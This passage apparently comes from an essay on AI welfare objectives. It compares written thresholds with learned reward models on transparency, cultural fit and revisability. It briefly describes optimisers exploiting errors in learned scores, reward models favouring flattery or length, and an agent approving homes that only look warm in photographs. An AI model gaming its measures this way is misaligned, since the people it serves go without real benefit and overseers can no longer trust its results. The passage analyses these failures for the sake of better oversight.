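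Laukkonen and colleagues instead propose AI that supports flourishing, with people and communities deciding what flourishing means for them. This is a fair objection to the view that an AI has nothing left to offer once it has avoided harm, but it does not show that an AI should pursue more welfare without limit. They also warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, because a system could then push people towards a life they had not chosen. If users decide what flourishing means, some will ask for a threshold. For example, a man might want help until he can cook a week of dinners, and then want the AI to stop suggesting recipes.

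### Written and learned objectives compared

Designers can choose between writing the objective down and learning it, or combine the two. The main differences are these:

| | Stipulated objective | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | Anyone can read the threshold | People have to look for it in the shape of the score |
| Cultural fit | Depends on who wrote it | Depends on who supplied the data |
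| Revisability | Someone has to decide to change it | New data can change it without a decision |
| Typical error | Omits something or sets the wrong level | Rewards length, flattery or low expectations |

The clearest advantage of writing the threshold down is that people can see it. A family that thinks a food benefit is too low can find the figure and dispute it. If a reward model levels off too early, someone would have to test the model before the family could know. Critics can also see who is responsible for a written threshold, while engineers can describe a learned one as simply what people prefer.

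Learning is better at picking up detail. Nobody could write down every local dish that counts as a proper lunch, but a system can learn from thousands of choices which ones people in Lagos or Leeds enjoy. This makes learning well suited to satisfiers, which vary from place to place. But how well the system fits a culture depends on whose choices it learns from. Kazeev and Phan point out that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever people the annotation budget happened to reach.

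Engineers can revise a learned objective by collecting new choices every month, but the AI may have shaped those choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many of their preferences through experience, through the tools they use and even through being asked. Patients, for instance, view a treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. An AI that plans meals also affects what people expect from a meal. If it plans richer meals each year and then learns from people's choices, its plateau may keep rising because of its own menus. If it plans worse meals, the plateau may fall. A written threshold can become outdated, but it doesn't change in this way, and a public body that revises it has to give a reason.

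An error in a threshold that designers set can be easier to find than errors in a learned score. If designers set a nutritional threshold at 50 when people need 60, everyone at the threshold is 10 short, and a doctor who examines a few of them may notice. Errors in a learned score can be rare and scattered among options that nobody has looked at, and an optimiser is likely to find them because it searches for high scores.

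Writing down the threshold doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because a system also has to measure how close people are to it. An agent told to give everyone "a warm, secure home" may need a learned model to judge from photographs and tenancy records whether a home qualifies. The agent can still favour homes that only look warm in photographs. To check for this, its designers would have to send someone to visit a sample of the homes it approved. They would need to choose that sample after the agent had started optimising, because its choices could include errors that weren't in the original data.
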